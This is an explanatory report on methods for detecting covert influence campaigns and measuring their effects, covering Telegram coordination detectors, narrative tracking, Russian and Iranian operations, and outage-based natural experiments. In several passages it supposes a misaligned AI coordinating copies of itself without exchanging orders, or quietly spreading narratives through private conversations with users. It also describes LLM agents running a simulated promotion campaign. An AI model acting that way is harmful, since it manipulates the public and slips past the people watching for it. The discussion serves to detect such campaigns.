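Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. These channels resemble a campaign because they repeat the same material, often openly. Anyone who publishes a list of suspicious channels should first check how often the detector flags ordinary members of each community. Otherwise, an investigation of one side's propaganda could mostly reflect that side's habit of sharing the same sources.

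### A simulation in which everyone looks coordinated

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of this part of Telegram. A language model simulated 100 of the real channels, using their earlier posts as examples. Another 20 channels, belonging to governments and state media, replayed their real posts to bring news into the simulation. Each hour, the simulated channels received a selection of recent messages, and the model determined what each channel would write or forward.

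The simulation followed the news fairly well. Although nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun in June 2025, their daily output about the conflict rose and fell with that of the real channels. The correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But their reaction was too weak. On the first day of the war, messages about the conflict roughly doubled in the simulation, while in reality they rose more than tenfold.

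Every detector failed when the researchers planted campaigns in this simulated world. The semantic detector, which had perfectly detected the same kind of paraphrase campaign among real channels, had an AUC of about 0.6. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic ones.

The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar. They all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, so their median score for semantic coordination was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. Scores can be this high because one post can match many others. The campaign channels also published far more ordinary posts than in the first test, which further diluted their message.

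Simulations written by a single model are therefore a poor test of semantic detectors, unless researchers first check that the simulated users are as varied as real ones. The result also suggests that if more people on real platforms let AI write their posts, ordinary accounts may come to sound alike, which would make campaigns harder to distinguish from them.

### When a campaign persuades other channels

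In some runs, the researchers made each campaign channel's posts visible to five organic channels. The organic channels rarely forwarded these posts, but in each run 10 to 15 organic channels began to restate the campaign's claims in their own words. No organic channel restated the claims in runs where none could see the campaign.

Some of these converts then looked like members of the campaign. In the two runs with a paraphrase campaign, the semantic detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the campaign's claims. An analyst can use semantic similarity to see that two channels are making the same point, but not to determine which of them started it or whether one believed the other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest adding evidence of each channel's history, its changing position in the network and the direction of influence.

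The evidence for this effect is weaker than it appears, because the detector was already flagging more than half of the organic channels in the simulation, and simulated users may be easier to sway than people. But any detector based on similarity would have this problem, since people convinced by a campaign will often sound like it. Investigators would have more innocent accounts to rule out as the campaign persuaded more people.

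### Accounts that suddenly change

An account's past can provide evidence that its latest posts don't. Operators often buy or reuse old accounts, as in the Chinese network whose accounts had once advertised Indonesian IT support. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) wrote each account's history as a string of symbols, with "T" for a post, "r" for a repost, "p" for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string recorded what each post contained, such as links, images or hashtags. The researchers cut the strings into sessions and measured how much each session differed from the one before.

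People's habits usually changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had repurposed them. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognize these patterns and tested it on 32 Twitter operations. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of covert accounts that a detector finds) and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

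| Method | 32 operations (average) | Botnet that used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behavior | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Shared retweets | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Synchronized activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The new method was clearly better on the 32 operations, but two older methods beat it on the botnet, whose 1,140 accounts posted text written by ChatGPT. Using AI to write the posts did not hide that these bots often amplified each other and were active at different times from the human accounts in the comparison.

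The average of 0.88 would not hold in a search for an unknown campaign. To classify each account, the researchers trained the method on all the other accounts in the same dataset, with the covert ones already labeled. They also used equal numbers of covert and ordinary accounts. If only one account in 100 were covert and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 13 flagged accounts would actually be covert. The method is therefore most useful to investigators who have confirmed part of a network and want to find the rest.

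### AI agents that coordinate without orders

Human operators have to tell their staff or their software what to do, and investigators sometimes find the instructions. AI agents may need very few instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten of them had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign.

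The researchers ran three versions of the campaign. In the first, the ten agents knew their goal but not who else shared it. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted a joint strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | About 0.62 |
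| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that came from the team | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |

The agents supported each other almost as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. One agent said it was reposting a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. Even agents that knew only their goal wrote very similar posts and mostly reposted each other.

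A misaligned AI running many copies of itself might be able to coordinate them in the same way. Developers might find no orders passing between the copies, because the copies would already share a goal. But developers could still look for the similar behavior that goal produced.

The campaign agents stood out here, unlike those in the simulated Telegram. One likely reason is that Orlando and colleagues based their ordinary agents on real Twitter users with opposing political views, which made those agents more varied. They also gave the ten campaign agents the same candidate and hashtag to promote, and didn't ask them to hide their cooperation. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave when, unlike a real swarm, they have no reason to be discreet.

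### How far the accounts spread their posts

Once investigators have identified coordinated accounts, they can estimate how much these accounts helped to spread content. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* by tracing cascades, the chains of reposts that follow an original post. For each coordinated account in a cascade, they counted only the ordinary accounts that reposted directly from it. They then compared the total with the highest total possible if the same number of coordinated accounts had held the best positions in the cascade.

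Coordinated accounts had little influence in 49,331 retweet cascades from the 2019 UK general election. Twitter's data linked every retweet only to the original author, so the researchers had to infer each cascade's path from who followed whom.

For state-backed operations, they used networks of who had retweeted whom. They simulated a post spreading from the covert accounts, where each account it reached had one chance to pass it on to each of its neighbors. Then they repeated the simulation from the same number of randomly chosen accounts, and from accounts at the core of the network. The results differed greatly between operations. In several, the covert accounts were at least as well placed to spread a post as the core accounts.

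The difference between the UK and the state-backed operations may reflect the kinds of accounts involved. Twitter had attributed the state-backed accounts to governments, while the UK accounts had only behaved alike, and some may have been ordinary party activists. The choice of method does not seem to explain the difference, because Di Marco and colleagues got consistent results when they rebuilt cascades from the retweet networks.

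## What does tracking the spread of narratives reveal?

Software that tracks narratives can show which stories are spreading, where they first appeared in public and which websites tend to publish them early. It is much worse at identifying who started a story, because much of what people tell each other is private and a single news event can start thousands of people talking at once.

### What counts as a narrative

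A narrative is a claim or framing that recurs in different words. For example, "hospitals run on AI, so a shutdown law will kill patients" and "they want to unplug your mother's doctor" express the same narrative. Narrative tracking groups texts by meaning, regardless of who wrote them, whereas the semantic detectors in the previous section compared accounts.

In practice, researchers often use a looser definition. *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) groups texts that address the same event or issue. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) puts three claims about Ryan Routh, who was charged with trying to assassinate Donald Trump, into one narrative. A TikTok post suggested a bigger conspiracy, a post on X reported the charge, and one on Truth Social called Routh the gunman. Such a group can grow because more people believe the conspiracy theory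 or because more people are reading the news.

### From articles to narratives

*Specious Sites* followed 1,334 websites that earlier researchers and fact-checkers had labeled unreliable, from January to November 2022. Each day, its software collected new articles and cut them into passages of up to 100 words. It then added each passage to the group closest in meaning, or started a new group if none was close enough.

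The researchers then discarded groups that had fewer than 25 articles or drew at least half their passages from one site. This left 52,036 narratives. They checked samples from 30 of these by hand and found that 98.9% of the passages belonged to the narrative the software had assigned them to.

The 25-article minimum removes spam but also hides a campaign's first few posts. Other systems have the same problem. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026) filtered out about half of the posts it collected as noise before sorting the rest into 37 narratives.

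Hanley and colleagues looked for bursts by comparing the number of articles about each narrative with the number a week earlier. In the last week of their study, the biggest increases concerned three real events: an attack on Nancy Pelosi's husband (from zero articles to 364), a deadly crowd crush in Seoul, and Elon Musk carrying a sink into Twitter's headquarters. Analysts can therefore use bursts to decide what to read, but can infer little from them about whether anyone is running a campaign.

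Even so, it could save fact-checkers time. Three major fact-checking organizations typically addressed a narrative between 49 and 83 days after it first appeared.

### Which sites lead and which follow

Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, extended the method to 4,076 sites rated reliable, mixed or unreliable by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that assesses news outlets. They extracted 146,212 stories from 29 million articles published over 18 months. They also trained a model to judge whether a passage was for or against its subject, so that they could separate, for example, a pro-vaccine article from an anti-vaccine one.

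They used an algorithm called NetInf to estimate which sites copied which. It searches for the set of links between sites that best explains the order in which they published each story. A single story is weak evidence of copying, since one site has to publish before another anyway. But if one site follows another on hundreds of stories, a link between them becomes more plausible.

The table shows the estimated share of copied stories that came from unreliable sites.

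| Sites doing the copying | All stories | Stories covered most by unreliable sites | Anti-Ukraine stories | Anti-vaccine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 10% | 44% | 53% | 51% |
| Mixed | 13% | 53% | 61% | 66% |
| Unreliable | 27% | 75% | 70% | 81% |

Unreliable sites had little influence on the news as a whole, but much more on a few subjects. The second column partly reflects how the researchers chose the stories, because the sites that publish most about a subject will often publish first.

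"Copying" is also a broad category. Among reliable sites, the one that anti-vaccine sources influenced most was Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims to rebut them. The average delay between a story and its supposed copy was 38 days, which is long for news, so some of these links probably connect sites that independently returned to the same subject.

The method uncovered one hidden relationship. A cluster of 338 sites with names like southindynews.com looked like independent local newspapers but largely repeated the same text. The researchers noticed the cluster from the timing of its articles, then used registration records to trace the sites to a single owner, Metric Media, which publishes computer-generated articles and promotes right-wing views.

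### Posts that trigger more posts

Researchers also want to know how much of a story's spread comes from people responding to earlier posts. They often use a Hawkes process, a model in which each post temporarily raises the chance of further posts. In the form that Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, describe, the expected rate of new posts at time t is

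λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate of posts prompted by outside events, tᵢ is the time of each earlier post, and φ is the boost from that post, which usually fades. Adding up the boost over time gives n, the average number of posts that one post directly triggers. If n is below 1, each background post starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − n) posts, including itself.

Suppose outside events prompt 10 posts a day about the shutdown law, and each post triggers an average of 0.6 more (n = 0.6). Those 10 posts trigger 6 more, which trigger 3.6 more, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.6), or 25 a day. If fake accounts wrote 2 of the original 10, they would be responsible for 5 of the 25, their own 2 plus the 3 those triggered. If n rose to 0.8, the same 10 posts would lead to a total of 50 a day.

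Researchers can estimate a separate n for each pair of communities to see which ones lead. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018) did this for links shared by accounts that Twitter had tied to Russia and Iran. For the links that Russian accounts had shared, the model attributed 1.3% of other Twitter users' posts to those accounts. On Gab, a small network popular with the far right, the figure was 1.9%. The model attributed 7% of the Russian accounts' posts to the rest of Twitter, so the operators seem to have followed ordinary users more than they led them. The analysis required a list of known fake accounts, and it tracked exact links, so it would miss a claim that spread in new words.

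A basic Hawkes process also fits sudden events poorly. In a student project, *Stochastics of News Article Propagation*, Wang, Madugula and Thavamani (2026) fitted one to news coverage of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. The model predicted 11.5 articles on the first day, but 489 appeared. Adding a term for an outside shock greatly improved the fit. In the revised model, each article led to about 0.72 more the next day. But the added term would fit a covert campaign's opening burst just as well, because it measures the size of a shock without identifying its cause.

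Forecasting a narrative's spread requires less certainty about its causes. *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction* (2025) sets the task of predicting whether a narrative on one platform will reach at least 10 posts on another within 3, 7 or 14 days. A good forecast would give moderators time to examine a narrative even if nobody knew who had started it.

### Iranian narratives on Bluesky

*Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tracked narratives about the 2026 war that pitted Iran against the United States and Israel. CSIS collected 9,012 posts dated February 28 to March 31 from the feeds of 19 suspicious accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Researchers sorted the posts using topic-modeling software and a Claude model, then combined the results into three main themes.

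| Theme | Average reposts | Reposts compared with other posts, in a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Iran as both victim and military success | 45 | 35% fewer |
| The war as Israel's choice | 54 | 20% more |
| Divisions within the US and among its allies | 150 | 41% more |

The study offers good evidence that, in this sample, posts about gas prices or corrupt leaders spread further than posts praising Iran's army. This suggests that an operator would gain more by joining an existing domestic argument than by defending a foreign government.

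The CSIS study provides much weaker evidence about who was behind the accounts. The researchers browsed Bluesky's Discover feed and chose accounts that resembled earlier Iranian operations. They looked for bot-like posting, links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged, and rapid changes of subject. CSIS says it does not claim that the accounts belonged to Iran or to any coordinated foreign operation. The links to flagged websites are the most specific clue, but a sincere sympathizer could share them too.

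The researchers also considered what the accounts said, including criticism of Israel and the Trump administration, which makes it unsurprising that the accounts spread such criticism. A poll cited in the study found that 61% of Americans disapproved of the war, so millions of people with no connection to Iran held similar views. The researchers took a cluster of Australian political hashtags as a sign of a possible Iranian-linked campaign in Australia, but Australians who opposed the war would have used the same hashtags.

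About 42% of the posts were ones the 19 accounts had reposted from other people. Some of the most popular messages may therefore have come from ordinary critics of the war. This would help explain why accounts chosen partly for their limited organic engagement had feeds full of widely shared posts.

The study's map of the network has a similar weakness. It shows 15 communities, most of which relied on one suspicious account. But the researchers linked ordinary users only to the 19 suspicious accounts, not to each other, so the map would tend to split into clusters around those accounts no matter who ran them. A comparison with 19 ordinary antiwar accounts would have shown which patterns were unusual. Without that comparison, the evidence is too weak to support removing the accounts, although CSIS recommends using AI agents to find accounts like these for human review and removal.

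### Estimating how much text AI helped to write

Another method counts the words in texts, regardless of what the texts claim. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 14 million biomedical abstracts. It extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often the word would appear in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual figure. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

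Earlier sudden rises in word use, such as those of "Zika" and "pandemic", happened because scientists had new subjects to study. In 2024, the words that rose were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, and a new disease would not explain their rise. By combining many such words, the researchers estimated that AI had helped with at least 10% of that year's abstracts.

The true share was probably much higher, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 percentage points. But 33% of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so AI could add it only to the other 67%. The minimum share of abstracts written with AI's help is therefore

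(0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.25

or 25%. Using larger sets of words, they estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025.

The method behind this estimate detects AI use but not persuasion, because a scientist who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of an honest paper leaves the same traces as one who asks it to invent results. In 2025, the estimated share was 72% in countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37% in countries where most are, which suggests that many authors wanted help with their English.

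An analyst could apply the method to political posts, given enough posts from before chatbots became common. If AI-associated words suddenly became more frequent on one side of a debate, the cause could be a covert campaign, or it could be that more of that side's real supporters had started using chatbots to write. The method also can't identify which posts AI wrote, and an operator could tell a model to avoid AI-associated words. People's own vocabulary is changing too, as some pick up words from chatbots and others avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

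### Missing sources and shared news

Narrative trackers date a story from its first appearance in their data, which may be long after it began. Suppose a rumor circulates in a private chat group on Monday, a blog publishes it on Tuesday and a newspaper covers it on Wednesday. An analyst who can see only public websites will identify the blog as the source. Rizoiu and colleagues note that word of mouth and email are hard to observe, and that posts from before a study began can influence later ones without appearing in the data.

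Watching a single platform makes it harder to tell where a narrative began. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* found that 99.2% of the 2,513 narratives active enough to be dated appeared on at least two of TikTok, X and Truth Social. A narrative that seems to begin on one of them may have come from another.

Publishing a story first also doesn't prove influence. *Specious Sites* describes a small antisemitic website, infostormer.com, as one of the most effective at starting narratives. For example, the site covered CNBC host Jim Cramer's apology for promoting Meta's stock before larger sites did. But the apology was public, so those sites could easily have learned of it elsewhere.

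Shared news can also make independent speakers sound alike, as it did for the Telegram channels in the previous section that relayed the same news agencies. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) found the phrase "president donald trump" in five of six Telegram channels at the same time, which is unsurprising during a major news event. Searches for identical text in *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles, can find coordinated operations or legitimate reprinting.

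*Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram During Political Turbulence* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) looked for coordination among nine Telegram channels run by international news organizations. The channels' coverage of Venezuela surged in early January 2026, but no two channels published nearly identical posts. Some tended to publish earlier than others, which the researchers attributed to how quickly their editors respond. The sample was small and lopsided, with 71% of the messages from the Russian state outlet RT and 12 or fewer from each of five other channels. Even so, the study illustrates that a surge in attention and a consistent order of publication can both occur without copying.

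These weaknesses would matter even more if a misaligned AI spread a narrative through private conversations with its users, because there might be no original public post to find. People in unconnected communities could start repeating the same framing at about the same time, much as they do after a television broadcast. NetInf would still label one site the leader, because it assumes each site got its story from another site in the data. A better clue would be a burst that no public event seemed to explain, although investigators would first have to rule out a video, podcast or private group they had missed.

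## Can a covert campaign be told apart from an organic trend?

Investigators can often prove that a group of accounts is fake, and sometimes who runs it, but they have rarely shown that such accounts changed public opinion. Opinion can shift quickly without any campaign, and operators tend to join arguments already under way. The best evidence comes from outside events that stop a campaign from posting while everyone else still can, but these events are easy to misread. In October 2026, politicians and newspapers spread the claim that Ukrainian drones had switched off Russian bots, and the data did not support it.

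### Fake accounts in real disputes

Suppose support for a law letting governments shut down AI systems falls by four points in a month. During that month, a trade association runs advertisements against the law under its own name, 300 fake accounts attack it, and a hospital cancels operations because a regulator has suspended its AI system. Any of the three could have caused the drop. An investigator who exposed the fake accounts would prove coordination and concealment, but still wouldn't know how much of the drop the accounts caused, if any.

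Covert operators often join existing disputes. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, attributed more than 80 X accounts that promoted Scottish independence to Iran. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, described accounts aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guard that claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela, Chile, Scotland, England and Ireland. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that the Scottish and Irish personas built a following with landscape photographs and criticism of the British government, then switched to promoting Iran. About 1.6 million people had voted for Scottish independence in 2014, so the accounts could blend in with many genuine supporters.

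Sincere people also pass on what covert accounts write. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans in 2016 mostly saw foreign operators' posts because ordinary accounts they followed had retweeted them. Retweets made up 75–80% of this exposure by election day. Many of the people who retweeted these posts would presumably have posted something similar anyway.

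During unrest, too, a covert campaign's presence can be mistaken for a cause. Harding (2026), in *Is Iran's 'bot army' to blame for violent protests across Europe?*, reported suspicions that bot farms and pro-Tehran influencers had intensified street protests in Albania and France. But French public sector workers also held a nationwide strike that November, after unions rejected the government's pay offer as too low. Iranian accounts cheering on a protest would show that someone in Iran took an interest in it. To show that they made it larger or more violent, an investigator would need more evidence, such as proof that people turned up because of a planted post.

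### How suddenly opinion moves by itself

The standard work on how US public opinion changes is *The Rational Public* (1992), in which the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than 1,000 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words over about half a century. Answers to more than half of the questions showed no significant change, and most of the changes were modest. Page and Shapiro called a change abrupt if opinion moved at a rate of at least 10 percentage points a year. Abrupt changes were more common on foreign policy, where a war or crisis can suddenly alter the facts, and Page and Shapiro could usually connect them to events.

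This stability is of limited help in detecting campaigns because, with the sample sizes of the time, a change generally had to reach about six points to count as significant. Opinion on a question that Page and Shapiro classed as stable could therefore have moved by almost six points, several times the shift that the experiments suggest an AI campaign could produce.

Views of leaders can move much faster than views of policies, even without a covert campaign. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to 86% within days.

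Polls can show a sudden swing when opinion has barely changed. After the first presidential debate of 2012, they appeared to show a large shift toward Mitt Romney. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel, Rivers and Rothschild, 2016) used panel data to show that most of the apparent shift came from changes in who answered the polls, and that real changes in opinion were small.

A covert campaign can be harder to detect in a slow trend than in a sudden one. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, or nearly two points a year. Activists campaigned for it openly, courts ruled on it, and many people learned that a friend or relative was gay. If a covert campaign had added a tenth of a point a year to that trend, no poll would have detected the difference.

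### Other signs and their innocent explanations

Speed is therefore weak evidence of a campaign, and movement in many groups at once is not much stronger. Page and Shapiro found that men and women, rich and poor, and people in different regions usually changed their opinions in parallel, probably because they were hearing about the same events. Analysts should therefore expect even groups that never talk to each other to move together. A shift would be more suspicious if it occurred only in the places a campaign was targeting and began in each place when the campaign arrived.

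The lack of an obvious trigger is also weak evidence of a campaign, because people respond to rent increases, bad weeks at work and videos the analyst has never heard of. Finding a trigger doesn't rule out a campaign either, because operators use the news. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, note that Russian accounts reacted to events such as Hillary Clinton's stumble at a September 11 commemoration in 2016. If Clinton's support had fallen that week, timing alone would not have shown whether the cause was the stumble, the honest coverage of it or the Russian posts about it.

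A shift limited to a few issues is weak evidence of a campaign, because many events affect only one issue. The hospital in the earlier example would turn people against the shutdown law without changing their views on taxes. A narrow shift is stronger evidence when related opinions move the other way. If people were becoming more worried about AI in general but more willing to let AI systems own property, it would be hard to explain both changes by ordinary experience.

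The most direct sign of a campaign's influence is that people who saw more of it changed their opinions more, but this can mislead because people choose whom they follow. Eady and colleagues found that Americans who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Partisans often rally to their party's candidate as an election approaches. If Republicans did so in 2016, the most exposed people would have moved furthest toward Trump even if the Russian posts had no effect.

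### Tracking the people who saw Russian posts in 2016

A panel survey can reduce this problem by comparing how people with similar starting opinions changed. Eady and colleagues linked a panel of 1,496 Americans to the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov surveyed the panel in April and October 2016 and again shortly after the election, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), a summary from New York University. Few studies combine opinions measured before the event with a record of what each person could have seen.

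Some 70% of the participants had at least one post from a foreign influence operation in their feeds, and 86% of those posts came from the Russian campaign. But the Russian posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month before the election, the average participant's feed contained the following:

| Source | Posts per day |
|---|---|
| National news media | 106 |
| US politicians | 35 |
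| Russian influence accounts | 4 |

Even the figure of four is misleading, because a small share of participants received nearly all the Russian posts. The top 1% accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the top 10% for 98%. The median participant saw none in a typical week of that month.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's positions on issues, polarization or how they voted. This is good evidence that the accounts did not convert large numbers of the people who saw them.

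The study is much weaker evidence against a small effect. A rough calculation, simpler than the researchers' own models, shows why. At least one foreign post appeared in the feeds of 1,042 participants, and none appeared in the feeds of the other 454. Suppose both groups answered a yes-or-no question twice, as consistently as the panel members in the earlier survey examples. Comparing the two groups' changes would then reliably detect only a difference of at least about five points. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 by less than one point each. The study can't rule out an effect of that size, but that isn't a reason to believe there was one.

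The sample also includes few heavily exposed people, since the top one percent of 1,496 is only 15. If the posts had radicalized one in ten of these heavy readers, the sample would have included only one or two radicalized people.

A comparison between exposed and unexposed people can also miss effects that reach both. If Russian accounts had persuaded journalists to cover a subject, people who never saw a Russian post would have read the resulting articles too, and the opinions of both groups would have shifted together. The study covered only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content. Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* quotes the researchers' caution that other aspects of the Russian effort may have had an effect.

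An earlier panel study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (2020), similarly found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behavior. Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats for a month and used private data from Twitter to see who had interacted with the agency's accounts. The people who interacted with the accounts tended to be heavy Twitter users who were already polarized, so there may have been little left to change.

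Bail and colleagues could not test for effects on the 2016 election because their data came from a year later, when Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts. A month is also a short time for opinions to shift. But the two studies agree despite having different weaknesses, which makes a large effect less likely.

Neither result can easily be applied to an AI swarm. The Russian accounts mostly broadcast to people who already agreed with them, but a swarm could seek out undecided people and talk to each of them for months. The studies are more useful as examples of how to measure a campaign's effect. With millions of participants, the same design could detect much smaller effects.

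### When a campaign takes a day off

Researchers could avoid the problem of self-selection if exposure changed for a reason unrelated to anyone's opinions. An event that does this is called a natural experiment. Suppose a campaign against the shutdown law targets two similar regions, and a power failure at the operator's office silences only the accounts assigned to the north. Over the next month, support for the law falls by 1 point in the north and 3 points in the south. The estimated effect of silencing the accounts is

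(change in the north) − (change in the south) = −1 − (−3) = +2 points

The southern accounts would therefore have reduced support for the law by about two points. This estimate is correct only if support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions. A factory closure in the south that month could produce the same numbers.

Almond and colleagues found a real event of this kind in Russian public holidays. Employees of the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg took these days off, while Americans don't observe them. The researchers examined 2.9 million English-language tweets that Twitter had linked to the agency and calculated that its activity fell by 35% on the holidays. In betting markets for the 2016 election, the Democrats' odds of winning peaked on the same days, as one would expect if the agency's activity normally helped Trump.

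The first finding is convincing and helps confirm where the operators worked. The second is much less convincing. The betting data began in November 2014 and the researchers used seven holidays a year, so they had only about 14 holidays before the election. Two of these, February 23 and March 8, 2016, coincided with Nevada's Republican caucuses and Michigan's primaries, which gave traders plenty of other news.

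The size of the effect is hard to explain too. Eady and colleagues' figures suggest that, even at the campaign's height, a 35% cut would have removed between one and two of the well over a hundred posts in the average user's feed each day. This is unlikely to have changed enough minds to move the odds the same day. In addition, betting odds measure what traders expect to happen, not what voters want.

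A misaligned AI would not take holidays, but the services it depended on would sometimes fail, and researchers could use those failures the way they would use holidays.

### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the technology company that runs Russia's main search engine. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in several political communities, including supporters of Germany's far-right AfD party, Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK, as well as critics of Anthony Fauci. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, helped spread the theory (DiResta, 2026, *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*).

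The main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. It showed that by October 11, automated traffic from Yandex had dropped to 0.4% of its recent high. But most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits web pages so that its search engine can list them. Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that the chart counted visits by verified bots, whose operators identify themselves. Social bots imitate people, so even Cloudflare can hardly measure them. As the chart spread, people took "bot" to mean social bots. In one version with 674,000 views, someone placed the Reform UK logo next to the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about the party.

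Graphika, a company that maps online communities, tested the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, which compares posting in communities associated with the AfD on two successive Sundays.

| | October 4 | October 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4% |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1% |

Over the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next, so a 4% drop was not unusual. None of the communities named in the viral posts lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities, where an outage at Yandex would have affected many ordinary users.

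Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a more dramatic chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart included no platform name or source. He wrote that the drop would be telling if confirmed. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

Graphika's comparison rules out the collapse that people described, but it could have missed a smaller drop. If Russian accounts had written 5% of the posts around the AfD and all those accounts had stopped posting, the total would have fallen by about 2,100 posts, well within the normal range. The comparison also can't show that these communities contain no Russian accounts, because the strikes would have silenced only operators who relied on Yandex's servers, and nobody had shown that any did.

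A more informative test is to list suspected accounts before an outage and check whether those accounts stop. Euromaidan Press' *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (2026) reports that LetsData, a disinformation-monitoring company, saw no break in the usual pattern of networks linked to Russia. X could run a much better test with its login records. Holnburger notes that outside researchers can apply for such data under European law, but that the process is slow and platforms often refuse.

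DiResta points out that much of the supporting evidence consisted of anecdotal reports that social media suddenly felt more pleasant. Someone who expects fewer hostile replies may notice fewer. In *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, Heer (2026) worries that blaming foreign campaigns for the hostility lets platforms and abusive local users avoid responsibility.

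### The Scottish accounts that went quiet in Iran

Another outage produced better evidence. On June 13, 2025, when Israel attacked Iran, a group of X accounts posing as supporters of Scottish independence stopped posting. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection, reports that the fake accounts stayed silent for 16 days and then returned with more pro-Iranian and anti-Israeli content. UK Defence Journal, a news site, wrote that the silence aligned "precisely" with a nationwide internet blackout in Iran from June 13 to 25.

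The accounts' silence doesn't closely match the blackout. Internet traffic in Iran fell sharply after June 13, but the near-total cutoff began on June 18 according to Worldcrunch and on June 19 according to Al Manassa. Connections began to return within about three days. The accounts went quiet five or six days before the near-total cutoff and stayed quiet for more than a week after the recovery began. The war itself may be a better explanation, because the operators could have fled, lost their office or received other orders. Either explanation places them in Iran, and Scottish activists had no comparable reason to stop for 16 days.

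Chance could explain some of the silence. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reports that Cyabra examined more than 5,000 pro-independence users and judged over a quarter of them fake. If 2% of 5,000 genuine users took a break that fortnight, 100 people would have looked like Iranian operatives. An investigator would have to know how many ordinary accounts normally go silent for that long. A UK Defence Journal headline also misquoted Cyabra's count, describing 26% of recent posts about independence as Iranian. The figure was a share of accounts, not posts, and an account can be fake without being Iranian.

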